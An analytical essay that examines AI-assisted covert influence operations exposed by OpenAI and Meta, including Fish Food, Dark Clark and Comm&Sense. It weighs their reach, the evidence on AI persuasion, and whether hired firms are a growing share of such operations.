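To produce one batch of posts for Fish Food, a user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI later found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since the same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, OpenAI concluded that the difference in followers was the more likely cause of the difference in views.

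The numbers mostly support this. The more successful tweet had roughly 2,600 times as many views, from an account with about 725 times as many followers, so audience size explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. The tweets also differed in wording and weren't randomly assigned to accounts. The batch contained no tweets by human writers, so it can't show whether AI text does better or worse than a person's. It does show that AI text gets almost no views when an account with few followers posts it, and most of the hired firms were paying their staff to post from such accounts.

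The operators of Dark Clark, which OpenAI exposed in October 2026, instead worked through the Social Research Center, which they controlled and which described itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. They hired researchers in the region under the invented name Mia Clark and paid their salaries, and the center published more than 60 articles, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation*. The employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category 5. OpenAI saw possible links to Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, but did not attribute the operation to a particular organization.

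A second Russian front, the International Burke Institute, suggests what the real employees added. It presented itself as an expert community in Israel and also had a website full of research, but OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled came from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI placed that operation at the lower end of Category 3.

But the incidents that won Dark Clark public attention relied more on forgery than on research. In Peru, the operators claimed to have written to schools from a fake education department address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. In Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about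 to cut off La Paz's water. Johnson reports that the government denied it. OpenAI could check the news stories and the denial independently of the operators' claims. The forgeries worked because schools, journalists and officials reacted to them, and their reactions reached people who would never have followed a fake account.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny reports that, in OpenAI's view, those that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but it is partly true by definition if the Breakout Scale is used to measure reach, because uncritical coverage in a mainstream outlet is enough for Category 4.

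### Does low engagement mean low influence?

People can be swayed by a comment without clicking on anything, so counting likes and replies may miss some of an operation's effect. Controlled experiments support this objection to some extent. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that a conversation with a model changed opinions considerably more than a short written message did.

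The participants in these studies had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot several minutes of their attention, whereas Comm&Sense had at most ten words in a crowded comment section. Nimmo's remark about distribution, which Michigan Public (2024) reported after the STOIC disclosure, is also an answer to this objection. He said a message has to reach people "in a way that seems credible" before it can persuade them.

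His reply is strongest when investigators know how many people saw a post. A tweet with 57 views cannot have changed many minds, however well ChatGPT wrote it. His reply is weaker for the comments that Comm&Sense left under news reports on Facebook, because those reports already had readers and OpenAI did not say how many people saw the comments. The firm may not have been trying to persuade those readers, either. Its prompts described a plan to inundate the comment sections, which could discourage other people from posting or make Marcos look more popular than he was. OpenAI judged that plan "at best, partially successful". Researchers would need to compare people who saw the comments with similar people who did not to find out whether the plan changed anyone's opinion, and OpenAI cannot do that with records of what the firm typed into ChatGPT.

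## Are commercial operators a growing share of influence activity?

Meta and OpenAI regularly catch hired firms running influence operations, but the cases they have published don't clearly show that these firms account for a growing share. Nimmo doesn't appear to have claimed that they do. Nimmo, Gleicher and Franklin (2023) come closest in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*, where they write that Meta continued to see for-hire organizations behind influence operations around the world, but this describes persistence rather than growth. Anyone who credits Nimmo with finding a rising share is inferring it from his case reports.

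Two of Nimmo's Meta colleagues went further. In May 2021 Nathaniel Gleicher, then head of security policy at Facebook, told reporters about "steady growth in PR campaigns and deceptive companies" that sold deception, according to CyberScoop. Lindsay Hundley, who co-wrote Meta's report on STOIC, later told Canadian members of parliament that Meta's data probably would not confirm a steady increase in influence operations overall, because the number had fluctuated over the years. But she called the rise of for-hire firms one of the most concerning trends, according to openparliament.ca. If the total is roughly flat and the firms' part of it is rising, their share must be rising too. Neither Gleicher nor Hundley quantified the growth in these remarks.

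### Half of Meta's networks in early 2023

Private entities were behind three of the six networks in Meta's report for the first quarter of 2023. This is the strongest figure in Nimmo's signed work.

The first was Xi'an Tianwendian Network Technology, an IT company in China. Meta linked people associated with it to a network that criticized Uyghur activists and Taiwanese politicians, among many others. The operators had set up a media company in Britain and posed as its invented employees to try to hire freelancers to record scripted videos. They also used Twitter to offer "part-timers" money to protest in Budapest against the financier George Soros.

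Predictvia, a Florida-registered firm that worked from Venezuela and the United States, used fake news outlets to attack a Guatemalan mayor and the president of the Honduran Congress. The third firm, the Groupe Panafricain pour le Commerce et l'Investissement (GPCI), was a political marketing consultancy in Togo whose fake news sites praised Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré. In *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2023*, Nimmo and Gleicher (2023) place this consultancy, apparently by mistake, in the Central African Republic, where an NGO had run an earlier version of the network.

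| Network's origin | Who Meta linked it to | Facebook accounts | Page followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Xi'an Tianwendian | 107 | 15,500 | None reported |
| Venezuela and United States | Predictvia | 24 | 6,700 | $1,650 |
| Togo and Burkina Faso | GPCI | 134 | 65,500 | $500 |
| Georgia | A government communications department | 80 | 138,000 | $33,500 |
| China (second network) | No organization named | 50 | 5,800 | $74,000 |
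| Iran | No organization named | 40 | 750 | None reported |

Firms ran half of all the networks, but three of the four that Meta attributed to a named organization. Their share also depends on what is measured. The three firms had 61 percent of the Facebook accounts, about 38 percent of the Page followers and 2 percent of the advertising money. The Georgian government's own staff reached more people than the three firms combined.

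One quarter's data can't show a trend, and six networks are a small sample. If Meta had found a firm behind the second Chinese network, firms would have accounted for two-thirds of the networks and most of the advertising money.

### The count across OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's reports cover a longer period. From May 2024 to October 2026 they describe 29 influence operations, counting an operation again when it returned. OpenAI says it has exposed 30. The difference may come from borderline cases in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), which has eight entries in its section on influence operations. The table leaves out three of them: a hoax about the use of AI, a spam network called Bet Bot and an entry on abusive reporting. The most recent report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers Dark Clark and the Iranian articles by invented journalists, which OpenAI calls "Bogus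 Bylines".

| Report | Influence operations | Case that points to a firm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | 5 | STOIC |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 5 | Stop News (probable) |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | 3 | DigitSol, in Ghana |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 5 | Comm&Sense, in the Philippines |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 2 | Stop News again (probable) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 4 | Trolling Stone (in part) |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | Data Center Bandwagon (probable) |
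| OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 | None |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2 | Bogus Bylines (possible) |

All but one of the reports have a single case that points to a firm. OpenAI named the company in three of these eight cases, none of them in 2026. In the other five, it either inferred from the work that a firm was involved or found a commercial operator but did not name it.

Firms account for two of ten operations in 2024, three of ten in 2025 and three of nine in 2026. The increase from 20 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2026 depends on a single extra case. If the 19 operations from those two years were randomly reassigned, ten to 2024 and nine to 2026, then 2026 would get at least three of the five firm cases about 44 percent of the time.

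The number of cases involving firms hardly changes from report to report. OpenAI described the case studies in its October 2024 report as a sample chosen to show the variety of what it had disrupted. If its later reports choose cases the same way, each would tend to include one commercial operation whether firms ran a tenth of all operations or half of them.

### Firms that work for states

The yearly figures also depend on how one counts private companies that work for governments. The best-known example is Doppelganger, a Russian operation that spreads anti-Ukrainian articles through a set of websites. OpenAI's May 2024 report treats it as a "persistent Russian threat actor" without mentioning a company, but two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, ran it. The US Treasury sanctioned both in March 2024 for running influence campaigns on behalf of the Russian government.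 OpenAI did notice that the operators' ChatGPT accounts fell into four clusters with different habits, as if separate teams handled comments, translation, French articles and German social media.

OpenAI handled a similar arrangement differently in June 2026, when it reported on the Chinese campaign about American electricity bills, which it calls Data Center Bandwagon. It described the operators as probable contractors and placed them in a "commercial ecosystem" that supports the Chinese state's priorities for public opinion. OpenAI did not mention the Russian contractors, although both operations had private operators and government clients.

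The company's staff also asked ChatGPT to write insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused. OpenAI had previously reported similar harassment of Li by a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, so the choice of targets wouldn't have identified the operators. In the other June 2026 case, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked, and a police contractor might well use the same vocabulary.

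Four ways of counting give four different pictures:

| What counts as commercial | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where OpenAI's evidence points to a firm | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| The same, plus Doppelganger's contractors | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Only firms with no known or reported government client | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 9 |
| All private firms, plus doubtful cases | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 9 |

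Adding Doppelganger almost removes the increase. The third count excludes work for governments as state activity, which removes Doppelganger, Data Center Bandwagon and, because of the reporting on the Israeli ministry, STOIC. This count peaks in 2025, but possibly only because nobody has yet identified the clients of that year's firms.

The last count has the largest increase and the weakest evidence. For 2026 it includes Fish Food, because Rybar offered its services for money, and Dark Clark, because it may be linked to a successor of Yevgeny Prigozhin's network. For 2024 it adds A2Z, an operation that mostly posted about Azerbaijan and its neighbors. OpenAI later connected A2Z to an operation that Anthropic had exposed, and that operation may have been the service that ran fake personas for paying clients.

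The second count is useful for finding out who does the work and the third for finding out who is behind it, but neither rises steadily.

### What the companies don't catch or publish

Even a clear rise in these tables would describe only operations that a company detected, investigated and decided to publish. Nimmo and his co-authors warned in 2023 that their report was "not meant to reflect the entirety of our security enforcements". Other companies publish less. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, compared platforms' disclosures in *Social Media Manipulation* and found that TikTok gave detailed information on covert influence operations, while X released no enforcement updates during the period studied. An operation that works mainly on X is therefore less likely to be counted, whoever runs it.

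Firms may also be easier to name than governments. A marketing company has a website, a business registration and former employees, and STOIC left a code repository exposed. A government office usually leaves fewer such traces. According to an article in Lawfare, Facebook and Twitter increasingly attributed operations to firms, such as the Saudi marketing company Smaat, rather than to governments. This could mean that governments were outsourcing more, or that the platforms had become better at finding contractors or more willing to name them.

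OpenAI can also only observe people who use its models. Axios noted in *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (February 2025) that operators may use open models more as those improve. OpenAI cannot see the prompts of someone who downloads a model and runs it on a private server. By June 2026, OpenAI was reporting that China's "cyber special operations", a program of covert online activity, emphasized Chinese models that operators run locally. OpenAI could not determine why the people behind Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs had used an American model instead.

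If state operators move to local models faster than firms do, firms will make up a growing share of the activity OpenAI sees, even if their share of all influence activity hasn't changed. The bias could also run the other way, because a small agency can download an open model as easily as a ministry can and has a business reason to avoid being named. Nobody outside these organizations knows which group is switching faster.

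### Independent counts

The best-known independent figures come from the Oxford Internet Institute's country-by-country surveys of organized social media manipulation. Its researchers found private firms at work in 48 countries in 2020, nearly double the number a year earlier. The number of countries with any organized manipulation rose much more slowly, from 70 to 81, so by this measure the commercial share grew quickly.

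But the researchers counted countries, so a country with one small agency counted the same as a country with twenty. They also relied heavily on news reports, which they checked against other literature and with local experts. Journalists had been paying more attention to hired firms by then, so some of the increase may come from firms that already existed but had not yet made the news. The survey ended in 2020, so it doesn't cover the period after ChatGPT appeared.

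A 2021 New York Times article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Disinformation for hire, a shadow industry, is quietly booming*, cited experts who thought that for-hire work was becoming more common everywhere and "outpacing operations conducted directly by governments". "Outpacing" could mean that hired operations already outnumbered government ones, or only that they were growing faster from a lower base.

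The *CIB & ATP Enforcement Intelligence Dashboard* is the newest tally, covering 214 operations from 71 of Meta's reports between April 2018 and the end of 2025. It has far more cases than OpenAI's series and sorts the organizations behind them by type. It lists 182 organizations under "Service Providers", but that total includes military units, political parties and NGOs as well as PR firms, so it doesn't show how many were hired firms. A yearly breakdown of operations by type of organization would be the best test so far of whether commercial operators' share is growing, although it would cover only what Meta chose to publish.

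Evidence about the wider market for fake accounts and likes is of limited use here. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2024* (2024) found that manipulation services had become cheaper, even from reputable providers in the United States and Britain. But most customers were businesses promoting spam, scams or other commercial material, so the market could grow without any change in the number of political campaigns.

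### Reasons to expect growth

The incentives favor outsourcing. According to the Lawfare article, a government that hires a firm can blame a rogue marketing agency if someone exposes the campaign, and can hire another firm if a platform bans the first. A ban may also achieve little, as it did with the Burkina Faso network. Facebook removed an earlier version in April 2021 and linked it to the NGO in the Central African Republic. Two years later the network was back with about 65,500 followers, this time linked to the consultancy in Togo.

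Firms also bring in clients who could not run an operation themselves. A mayor's rival in Guatemala probably has no propaganda staff but might be able to afford a few dozen fake Pages. Hundley told the Canadian parliamentarians that for-hire firms democratize the tactics of foreign influence operations. Growth from such clients would add operations without replacing any that governments run directly.

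EUvsDisinfo, a project of the European Union's diplomatic service, argues that private firms have taken over work that authoritarian governments and their intelligence agencies used to do. The cases only partly support this. Georgia's government used its own communications staff for an influence operation in 2023, and the FBI has attributed some of the Chinese operation Spamouflage to a unit of the Ministry of Public Security. Outsourcing also isn't new. The Internet Research Agency, which targeted the 2016 US election, was a private company financed by Prigozhin. Some of the apparent shift from states to firms may be a change in how investigators describe the same arrangement.

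A count of operations may also miss commercial growth, because one firm can serve many clients. OpenAI recorded STOIC as a single case, although the firm may have had several clients. If such a firm doubled its client list but kept using the same accounts, OpenAI would still report it as one case.
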